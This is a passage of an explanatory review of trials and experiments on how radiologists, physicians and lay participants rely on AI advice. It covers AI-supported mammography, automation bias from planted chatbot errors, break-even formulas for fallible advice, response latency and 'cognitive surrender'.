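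Applying these rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. That difference of 76 matches the 29 per cent increase in detection from an earlier analysis, cited in Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses*. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings (about 82, compared with 93 without AI).

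Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may have spared women harder treatment later, or led to treatment for some cancers that would never have harmed them. Sensitivity can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures the share of cancers found, whether or not they would have caused harm. It improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which suggests that the extra cancers were not mostly harmless. The results do not include deaths from breast cancer.

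The clearest gain was a reduction in radiologists' reading workload, which interim results put at 44 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that would come from dropping all second readings. Even if the AI had found no extra cancers, cutting the reading by almost half without reducing safety would matter in a country short of radiologists.

These results are compatible with the harm that Taib and colleagues measured. Suppose an AI misses a quarter of all cancers, and radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in their test. Radiologists would then miss eight more cancers in every 100. Screening would still find more cancers overall if the AI helped them find more than eight others. The trial measured the net effect, which includes any automation bias, so its results can't be used to work out how much bias there was. They also can't be used to separate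 the effect of the marks from that of the sorting.

Other ways of dividing the work may do as well. Gilbert, Darzi and Ashrafian (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested an AI in place of the second reader on past mammograms from 50,000 women in Britain. Twenty-two readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed a further decision. The results were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5 per cent, though the readers' decisions did not affect any patient's care.

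Only a trial in a real programme can show what happens when patients' care depends on the readings. Pesapane recalls that American clinics adopted an earlier generation of software, computer-aided detection, on a large scale. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women found none of the expected benefit. Early reader studies had suggested that the software improved accuracy, according to a comment on the cardiologist Eric Topol's newsletter. Experiments can therefore be too optimistic about AI as well as too pessimistic.

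### Whether anyone needs to understand the model

The Swedish trial provides evidence that screening with AI works, and this evidence doesn't depend on understanding how the software scores an image. The philosopher Alex John London has argued that this kind of evidence can be enough. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, and treats London's argument as the best objection to its position.

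London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and that they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works. Engineers understand the relevant physics well enough to explain why a bridge will hold, but much of the biology of disease is not well understood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could because they thought this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes London's point that doctors' own judgements also form "in the clinician's head", where others often can't examine them.

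Like computational reliabilists, London thinks a tool should be judged by its proven accuracy at a specific task, compared with the alternatives. If people chose a less accurate tool because they could understand it, some patients would die as a result. London calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley and co-authors dispute this charge and defend the value of interpretable AI.

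The comparison with drugs is useful for judging whether a treatment works, but less so when conditions change. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, whereas an AI's accuracy can depend on the scanner, the patients and the software version. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a test, on about 31,500 other examinations, of a slightly later version of the software used in the Swedish trial. The software was about as reliable as radiologists when it cleared a mammogram, but it recalled more women and raised more false alarms. The test compared the software alone with radiologists, so it doesn't contradict the trial, but it shows that good results from one way of using a tool don't guarantee good results from another.

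American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, while Swedish clinics have two, so most American clinics couldn't halve their workload by dropping the second reading. They also recall more women unnecessarily and often use three-dimensional images. London could reply that an American hospital should run its own tests, which is right, but testing is slow. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its main result in 2026, and the software had years to change in between. Knowing what a model responds to could help a hospital predict which changes will matter before it has test results.

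Patients who are unlike those in the trial raise a similar difficulty. Doctors face it with drugs too, and often have to guess how an older or sicker patient will respond. But a radiologist may know something the AI was never given, as Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with clinical histories showed. An average result doesn't show how much weight to give a particular fact about a patient against the software's score. Knowing which information the software used helps a radiologist judge this, even without understanding how it computed the score.

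*“Just” accuracy?* argues that when AI helps decide who gets scarce medical resources, a fair procedure requires explanations. Someone refused an operation may want to show that the decision rested on a mistake, and the system's high average accuracy doesn't help them do that. This argument seems strong when patients have competing claims. It applies less to a screening mammogram, because a woman who doubts the result can ask another radiologist to look at the image, and whether she has cancer doesn't depend on how the software reached its score.

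Responsibility is harder to settle, because someone must still answer for a missed cancer. *Diffused responsibility* discusses AI that advises a meeting of cancer specialists, and notes that on London's view, clinicians and patients might not care about the AI's reasoning as long as it was accurate and well embedded in clinical work. A hospital can take responsibility for choosing the software, testing it on local patients and watching for changes, none of which requires an explanation of each score. But a radiologist who overlooks a cancer the AI didn't mark can't cite the trial as a defence, because the trial left that decision to radiologists. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests that feeling responsible for the decision may reduce automation bias.

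Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against opaque AI that acts autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations. The AI in the Swedish procedure lacks explanations but does not act autonomously. The procedure supports London's central point, but the objections show that people still need to know where a model was tested, what information it receives and how its errors tend to arise.

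### Trusting a procedure and judging one scan

The trial justifies trust in the whole procedure it tested, including the software version, the score at which a second radiologist joins, the type of mammogram and how Swedish radiologists use the software's marks. A hospital would be following a different procedure if its radiologists recalled every woman whose scan the software marked, or never looked closely at unmarked areas. If radiologists came to rely on the software more than they did in 2021 and 2022, the hospital would no longer be following the tested procedure, and screening could get worse even if the software stayed as accurate.

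The trial's figures imply that for every 1,000 women screened with AI, radiologists recalled about six who had cancer and 15 who didn't, and missed one or two cancers. Although these results are excellent, a radiologist can't use them to tell which group a particular woman belongs to. To judge that, the radiologist has only the image, the woman's history and the software's mark, which is partly a second reading of the same image.

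Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line every time they overrule the software or it changes their mind. After a year, these notes could show where the tool tends to fail on a department's own patients. They would reveal false alarms fairly quickly, because further tests usually settle whether a recalled woman has cancer. Missed cancers would take longer to identify. At the trial's rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about eight interval cancers from them, some of which would be found only two years later.

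## Physicians consulting chatbots about diagnoses

Unlike mammography software, which does one narrow job, a chatbot can answer a physician's questions about almost any patient in fluent prose. In an early randomised trial, access to one hardly helped. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Everyone could use their normal references, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used ChatGPT scored the answers.

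Physicians' median score was 76 per cent with ChatGPT and 74 per cent without. The true effect could plausibly range from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The researchers also tested GPT-4 alone on the cases, and its median score was 92 per cent. That figure comes from only 18 answers, three for each case, so the size of GPT-4's lead is uncertain. Even so, physicians with access to a tool that was probably better than they were at this test did little better than colleagues without it.

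### Why access to GPT-4 hardly helped

The physicians may have read the chatbot's correct answers and rejected them, the way many forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' study rejected a better model. But Goh and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the physicians may also have used the chatbot badly. The researchers had refined their own prompt and always gave GPT-4 the whole case. The physicians had no training in using it, and 16 of the 25 with access used chatbots less than once a month, if at all. Someone who asks GPT-4 only whether a rash fits a particular disease gets much less from it than someone who pastes in the full case.

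The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. A correct final diagnosis earned two points, no more than a single well-chosen next step did, and most of the other points were for written reasoning. A language model can easily fill in every box, while a physician with ten minutes per case may know the answer but write little. Physicians with ChatGPT had 1.9 times the odds of reaching a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct, though this difference could be due to chance.

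Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether better prompting would help. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 other physicians, but gave GPT-4 detailed standing instructions. It analysed each case, listed where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians who saw its analysis before answering averaged 85 per cent. Those who answered first averaged 75 per cent, then 82 per cent after seeing its analysis. GPT-4 alone averaged 87 per cent.

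Some of the rise from 75 to 82 may have come from taking a second look at the case, because nobody revised their answers without AI. A second look is less likely to explain the 85 per cent. Beforehand, 91 per cent of these physicians had said they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning. The comparison between the two trials is inexact because they involved different people, but it suggests that much of the missing benefit in 2023 was due to how physicians used the chatbot, not to distrust.

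The order of the answers affected both the physicians and GPT-4. Physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored about 9 per cent higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians also defer more to a language model when they see its explanation first, which helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong. When physicians answered first, GPT-4 tended to repeat their diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time if the physician had already entered them, compared with 3 per cent if not. Physicians may therefore mistake a repetition of their own answer for confirmation.

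### Whether training helps

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), has run three trials with physicians in Pakistan who had training in AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes the earliest, which ended in May 2025. Its 58 physicians had each taken a 20-hour course that, according to LUMS, covered how to recognise an AI's mistakes. Those who could use GPT-4o scored 71.4 per cent on average, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 per cent. The table lists these results alongside those of the American trials.

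| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| American physicians, ordinary ChatGPT | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| American physicians, GPT-4 with standing instructions | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Physicians in Pakistan, GPT-4o after training | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

The physicians in Pakistan closed about 70 per cent of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI, while Goh and colleagues' physicians closed about an eighth. The course may not explain this difference. Both groups in Pakistan had taken it, so the trial measured only what GPT-4o added for trained physicians. The unaided physicians there also started from a much lower score, which left more room for good advice to help. The American physicians who used GPT-4 with standing instructions got most of its benefit without a 20-hour course.

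None of these trials isolated the effect of training, which would require training a random half of the physicians and letting everyone use the chatbot. The nearest evidence from Goh and colleagues is that physicians who already used chatbots more than once a month scored 5 points higher with ChatGPT, while the others scored half a point lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

The trained physicians did more than copy the AI's answers, however. LUMS reports that they outscored the AI in 31 per cent of cases, which Qazi said involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of those higher scores probably reflect ordinary variation, but if Qazi is right about the rest, the physicians were correcting GPT-4o's oversights.

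### Planting errors in the advice

Qazi's team next tested how well physicians trained to use AI cope with wrong advice from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o.

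Half the physicians received GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70 per cent of the participants in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

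| Average score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. A reasonable alternative to the top-choice diagnosis earned half marks, so the score for that diagnosis isn't exactly the share that physicians got right. It also makes up much of the score for diagnostic reasoning. *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), the plan registered in April 2025, gave the top diagnosis two points, but the later record gives it 18. The heavier weighting emphasizes what matters most to the patient, but it prevents direct comparison with Goh and colleagues' scores.

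Wrong recommendations did more harm than the averages show, because half of the cases in the altered group had no planted error. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the 14-point drop across all six cases means a 28-point drop on those three. If the 30 per cent who never consulted the chatbot were also unaffected, the drop among the others was about 40 points. Physicians who noticed an error may also have begun to doubt the good advice, so some of the drop may have come from the cases without errors.

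This is strong evidence of automation bias. Both groups had the same cases, training and access to advice, and the physicians who received the errors were chosen at random, so the difference must be due to the errors or to luck. The physicians were free to ignore the chatbot. Twenty hours of training, some of it on evaluating a model's output, didn't protect them, though untrained physicians might have done worse.

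The trial can't show whether physicians would have been better off without the chatbot, because every participant had access to it. The gap between scores with right and wrong advice combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Suppose physicians average 85 per cent on a case with right advice and 57 per cent with wrong advice. The trial could produce these averages whether physicians would have scored 75 per cent or 60 per cent alone. If they would have scored 75 per cent, right advice raises the score by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 18, so the tool helps on balance only if more than 64 per cent of its advice is right. If they would have scored 60 per cent, right advice raises the score by 25 points and wrong advice lowers it by 3, so the tool helps if more than about 11 per cent of its advice is right.

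An experiment in Spain gives a better idea of the net effect, since its AI made its own mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some consultations. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8 per cent of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8 per cent if it was hidden.

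Doctors therefore often made the same mistake as the assistant when working without it, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall, doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it, so the help outweighed the harm. The comparison somewhat favours the assistant, because the unaided doctors couldn't look anything up. At least one of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

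### A traffic light beside the recommendation

In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a trial of a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw a nudge, a prompt that steers choices without restricting them.

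The nudge had two parts. The top of the panel showed how often ChatGPT was right on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it could be wrong. Each recommendation also had a confidence rating and a coloured light beside it. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher than that but below 100 per cent, and green only if all three models were completely confident.

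Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on average, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The abstract gives only this combined figure for all six cases, so we can't tell how the nudge affected responses to right and wrong advice separately. Physicians might have gained about 15 points on the cases with wrong advice and stayed the same on the others. They might instead have gained 20 points on the cases with wrong advice and lost about 5 on the others, if the lights made them doubt good advice too. The nudge would be useful in this trial under either pattern, but under the second it would lower average scores in a clinic where the advice is right nine times in ten.

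Planted errors are probably also easier for other models to catch than natural ones. GPT-5.1 might never have made the mistakes that researchers insert, but it may rate its own mistakes highly, and the other two models may be wrong in the same way. The light could then be green when the physician most needs a warning. If the three models can spot a bad recommendation, a hospital could instead have them correct it before any physician sees it. That might help more than a coloured light, but the trial didn't test it.

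### How often the advice must be right

Whether fallible advice helps depends on how often it is right, how often the physician would be right alone, and how the physician responds to it. Suppose the physician would be right alone in a share h of cases and the advice is right in a share q. Let a be the physician's relative AI reliance (how often they switch to right advice after a wrong first answer) and r their relative self-reliance (how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice). If the physician and the AI make unrelated mistakes, then:

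share of cases gained = q × (1 − h) × a

share of cases lost = (1 − q) × h × (1 − r)

The gains and losses balance when:

q = h(1 − r) / [h(1 − r) + (1 − h)a]

For a physician who always copies the advice, a is 1 and r is 0, so the break-even point is h. The advice helps this physician only if it is right more often than the physician. A more selective physician can benefit from less accurate advice.

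*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When the model's answer came with a source that appeared to support it, they adopted right advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without such a source. However, they resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time when it came with such a source, compared with 92 per cent when it did not.

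With these rates and h at 0.708, the formula shows that advice without a supporting source leaves physicians' overall accuracy unchanged when it is right 36 per cent of the time. For advice with a supporting source, which physicians trust more, the figure is 67 per cent. The more trusting response gives better results than the cautious one when more than about 76 per cent of the advice is right. Of 1,000 cases, physicians would get 292 wrong alone. If 90 per cent of the advice is right, trusting physicians correct about 202 of those errors and change about 46 right answers to wrong ones, while cautious physicians correct 89 and change 6. The trusting physicians end up right in 86 per cent of cases and the cautious ones in 79 per cent.

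Adding sources might not change physicians' behaviour by the same amount. Participants judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and those already persuaded by the answer may have judged its sources more generously.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally harmful. In the emergency department, giving a blood thinner to a patient who didn't need it may do more harm than waiting an hour for a scan, or much less. If spoiling a right answer does three times as much harm as failing to correct a wrong one, the break-even point for the trusting response rises from 67 to 86 per cent. Assuming that physicians and the AI make unrelated mistakes is optimistic too, since some cases are hard for everyone. When both fail on the same cases, there are fewer cases where advice can help or mislead, and the net gain is usually smaller.

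Finally, the formula does not include time. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher in a later trial on managing patients' care but took longer. In the Spanish experiment, consultations with the assistant were about 11 per cent longer. A tool just above the break-even point would not be worth the extra minutes.

### Stronger models and harder cases

Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current models. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could consult references, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). Physicians without references diagnosed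 22 per cent correctly, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On emergency-department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians 47.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, reported diagnostic accuracy of 79.9 per cent with OpenAI's o3 model, or 85.5 per cent in a version that spent three times as much on tests. 凤凰网 notes that much of the system's ability comes from the underlying models rather than from Microsoft's arrangement of agents. Physicians who consult an ordinary chatbot should therefore also benefit from progress in these models.

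The study compared the AI alone with physicians alone, so it doesn't show how well physicians would do with MAI-DxO's advice. The table gives estimates of this, calculated with the formula from the rates at which physicians adopted right advice and resisted wrong advice. The "trusting" estimates use the rates for advice with a supporting source, and the "cautious" estimates use the rates for advice without one. Those rates come from other questions and a different tool, and may well change on harder cases. The last row is hypothetical.

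| Physician and cases | Right alone | AI right | With cautious use | With trusting use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists, very hard cases | 36% | 83% | 54% | 73% |
| Physicians, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 61% | 74% |
| Specialist, very hard cases | 85% | 83% | 88% | 85% |

For generalists facing very hard cases, trusting the advice breaks even if only 32 per cent of it is right, and MAI-DxO is right far more often than that. Both ways of using it would help them a great deal but leave them less accurate than the AI alone. As models improve, a wrong recommendation may still mislead a physician as badly as it did in 2025, but there would be fewer of them, so the harm that Qazi's team measured matters less on balance and under-reliance matters more.

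That conclusion depends on the physician being much less accurate than the AI. 凤凰网 and 박 point out that hospitals usually refer cases this difficult to specialists or teams, and the study didn't include any specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the cases were also simulated, so the results don't establish any benefit to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real cases.

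If a specialist would be right 85 per cent of the time alone, the trusting response breaks even only when 83 per cent of the advice is right, which is MAI-DxO's score, so the specialist would gain almost nothing from it. Using the same advice cautiously would add about three points, because the specialist would overrule most of its mistakes and still accept some of its corrections. An equally cautious generalist would give up 19 points.

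## Fast answers and hurried users

The physicians in Goh and colleagues' study had about ten minutes for each case. Many users of decision support have much less, even though the tool answers in seconds. A quick answer may seem better or worse to them than a slow one with the same content, and they may not have time to check it. The deadline, not the tool, causes this lack of time. If a doctor must decide within four minutes, an answer that takes four seconds leaves her almost all of that time for checking, while one that takes two minutes leaves her half.

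### Answers that seem more thoughtful after a wait

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested whether a delay changes people's opinion of an answer. They gave 240 American adults a chat window connected to GPT-4o and delayed the start of every answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text then appeared at the same pace for everyone. Each participant did three tasks with the chatbot's help, all with the same delay. The tasks included writing a slogan and improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of changing careers.

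On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on average after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44), but usefulness ratings after 20 seconds didn't differ reliably from either. The same model wrote all the answers and the delays were artificial, so waiting longer didn't improve the text. Participants sent about the same number of prompts at each delay, so those who waited longer don't seem to have got better answers by trying harder.

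These differences are small, and the researchers compared seven ratings, which increases the risk that one or two differed by chance. The result for usefulness is the weaker of the two. Ratings of trust did not change reliably with the delay. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while about 45 per cent said it had little or no effect on them. A few suspected a technical fault, mostly after the longest waits.

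Many chatbots now display "thinking" while users wait for an answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before the advice appeared, some saw a five-second panel in which the chatbot stressed either its expertise or its concern for their feelings. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice for every group, so the panel didn't show how the chatbot had arrived at its advice.

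People who saw the panel about expertise gave the chatbot 72 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 62 from those who saw no panel. Three of the four questions behind this score were about understanding. Their ratings of the chatbot's competence were not reliably higher. The panel added both text and a wait, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the wait. But the wait can't explain all the results, because both kinds of panel lasted five seconds and the one about feelings made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive than the one about expertise.

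### Forecasts that seem worse after a wait

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes experiments in which people thought less of an algorithm's predictions when they took longer to produce. In one experiment, 486 people imagined being sales officers and read forecasts that a colleague or an algorithm had supposedly made quickly or slowly. On a seven-point scale, they rated the colleague's slow forecasts as much more accurate than the quick ones (4.85 against 3.34), but the algorithm's slow forecasts as slightly less accurate (4.69 against 4.91).

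The same preference appeared when people had money at stake. In another experiment, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, along with the time each had supposedly taken, which was either quick (about 1 to 3 seconds) or slow (11 to 13). Each person then chose three predictions and earned five pence for each that came true. The researchers had assigned the times at random, so speed was unrelated to accuracy, but 63.5 per cent of the choices were quick predictions. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the English league than the British participants did.

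These delays are close to Tan and colleagues', so the length of the wait doesn't explain why the results differ. The difference in study design doesn't explain it either. Most of Efendić and colleagues' participants could compare quick and slow answers, while each of Tan and colleagues' participants experienced only one delay. But Efendić and colleagues ran another football experiment in which each person saw only quick or only slow predictions, and the slow ones still got lower ratings. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the twelfth.

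A better explanation is that people judge a delay by how hard they think the task is. In the sales experiment, 79 per cent of participants thought forecasting was easy for an algorithm, and 81 per cent thought it was difficult for a person. A slow answer suggests care if the task is difficult, but may suggest that something has gone wrong if it is easy. Efendić and colleagues tested this with two groups of 100 people by telling them that some forecasts were very difficult because the forecaster had only one or two facts to go on. People rated slow forecasts as more accurate than quick ones when the task was difficult. When it was easy, the preference disappeared in one group and reversed in the other. But it still mattered whether a person or an algorithm had made the forecast, so difficulty is only part of the explanation.

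People may therefore welcome a pause before a chatbot's career advice because they think good advice is hard to write, but dislike one before a football forecast because they expect a formula to produce it instantly. This is still a guess, because neither team varied both the difficulty of a chatbot's task and the delay before its answer. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that the designers of compar:IA, a French website for comparing chatbots, expect faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable, while other researchers expect users to see a delay as a sign of care.

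A delay is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. It can depend on the length of the question, the internet connection and how many other people are using the service. Designers can also lengthen it deliberately, as Tan and colleagues did. Some models do answer hard questions better when they reason for longer, so choosing a slower mode can be worthwhile. But within the same mode, an answer may take longer because the question was harder. Suppose a tool takes 4 seconds on routine cases and gets 95 per cent of them right, but takes 40 seconds on difficult cases and gets 70 per cent right. A doctor who trusts slow answers more would trust the tool more on the difficult cases, where it is less reliable.

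### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers and whether a deadline makes this more likely. Their three experiments, including a small online repeat of the first, had 1,372 participants. Each person tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

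Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short justification either way.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, about a third of them without the chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 31.5 per cent of those for which it had the wrong one, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. Average confidence was 77 per cent with the chatbot and 65 per cent without. Confidence was not reliably lower among people who happened to get more wrong advice. People with the chatbot solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles overall, so access to it raised their confidence by 12 percentage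 points but their accuracy by only about 5.

Some reports of this research say that people accepted 73 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, and others say 80 per cent. Both figures are in the paper, and both count only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. In the laboratory, participants consulted it on 52.8 per cent of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, and followed it on 79.8 per cent of those. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 42 per cent of all the puzzles for which it was available. The lower figure, 73.2 per cent, pools all the experiments, including the one in which some participants had a financial reason to be careful.

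Even 42 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants didn't record an answer before consulting it, so we can't tell which of them changed their minds. But wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles. If it affected only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, it led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 of them. People followed wrong advice on about 80 of every 100, so they would probably have got about 53 of those 80 wrong without it.

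### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for accepting an AI's answer uncritically. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and Shaw and Nave propose AI as a System 3 outside the brain. In cognitive surrender, the answer comes from System 3 and the person never starts deliberating.

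However, the experiments recorded people's answers but not how carefully they had thought. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. But someone who followed the chatbot might have studied its justification closely and found it convincing, and someone who rejected it might have solved the puzzle alone, which isn't offloading.

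They also concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is statistically better than the user can be the best policy. In their own study, a participant who always copied the chatbot would have solved about 50 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than the 45.8 per cent people solved without it. Participants also had little reason to suspect that the researchers had instructed it to give wrong answers. The greater danger is that people who defer without realising it may not notice when a tool becomes less accurate, which would make their trust unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

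### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one of their puzzles, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each. The deadline made people less accurate with and without the chatbot, but it did not make them more likely to follow wrong advice. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3 per cent of the time with the deadline and 74.6 per cent without. They followed correct advice less often with the deadline (67.4 per cent against 80.3 per cent without it), perhaps because some ran out of time before entering the answer.

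An analysis of all the experiments together seems to contradict this, since the deadline roughly tripled the estimated odds of surrender. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost no increase to a tenfold one. It also compares people who followed wrong advice with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle, and the deadline made the puzzle much harder to solve. Hurried people rejected the wrong advice and found the right answer only 6 per cent of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without the deadline. They rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong 14 per cent of the time, about 8 points more often. Some of them seem to have doubted the chatbot but had no time to work out the answer.

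The deadline also made the chatbot more worthwhile, because people did so badly without it. The table compares the results of participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice with all participants' results on the one puzzle without it.

| | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |

With the deadline, correct advice raised accuracy by about 39 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 21. Using the chatbot would therefore help if it were right more than about 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent without the deadline. These are rough estimates, since people who often consulted the chatbot may have been better or worse at the puzzles than the rest. The same reasoning applies to a battle manager who would need 16 minutes to plan unaided and has only one. Accepting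 a plan without checking it is risky, but it may be better than writing one in a minute.

### Payment and immediate feedback

In the third experiment, 450 people worked online without a deadline. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2 per cent against 87.6), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

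| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All puzzles with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

Much of the improvement came from people solving the puzzles better, which they did even without the chatbot. Wrong advice lowered paid participants' scores by about 19 points, compared with 12 for unpaid participants, because the paid participants would have solved more of the puzzles without it. Overall, the chatbot raised unpaid participants' scores by about 7 points and did not improve paid participants' scores. A tool that is right half the time is of little use to someone who can solve nearly two-thirds of the puzzles alone. The figures without the chatbot are less precise than the others because they come from one puzzle per person.

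The experiment can't show whether the payment or the feedback mattered more, because participants received both or neither. Feedback would have shown them within a few puzzles that the chatbot was often wrong. Doctors, who rarely get such quick feedback, might not improve as much.

### Making people decide first, ask or wait

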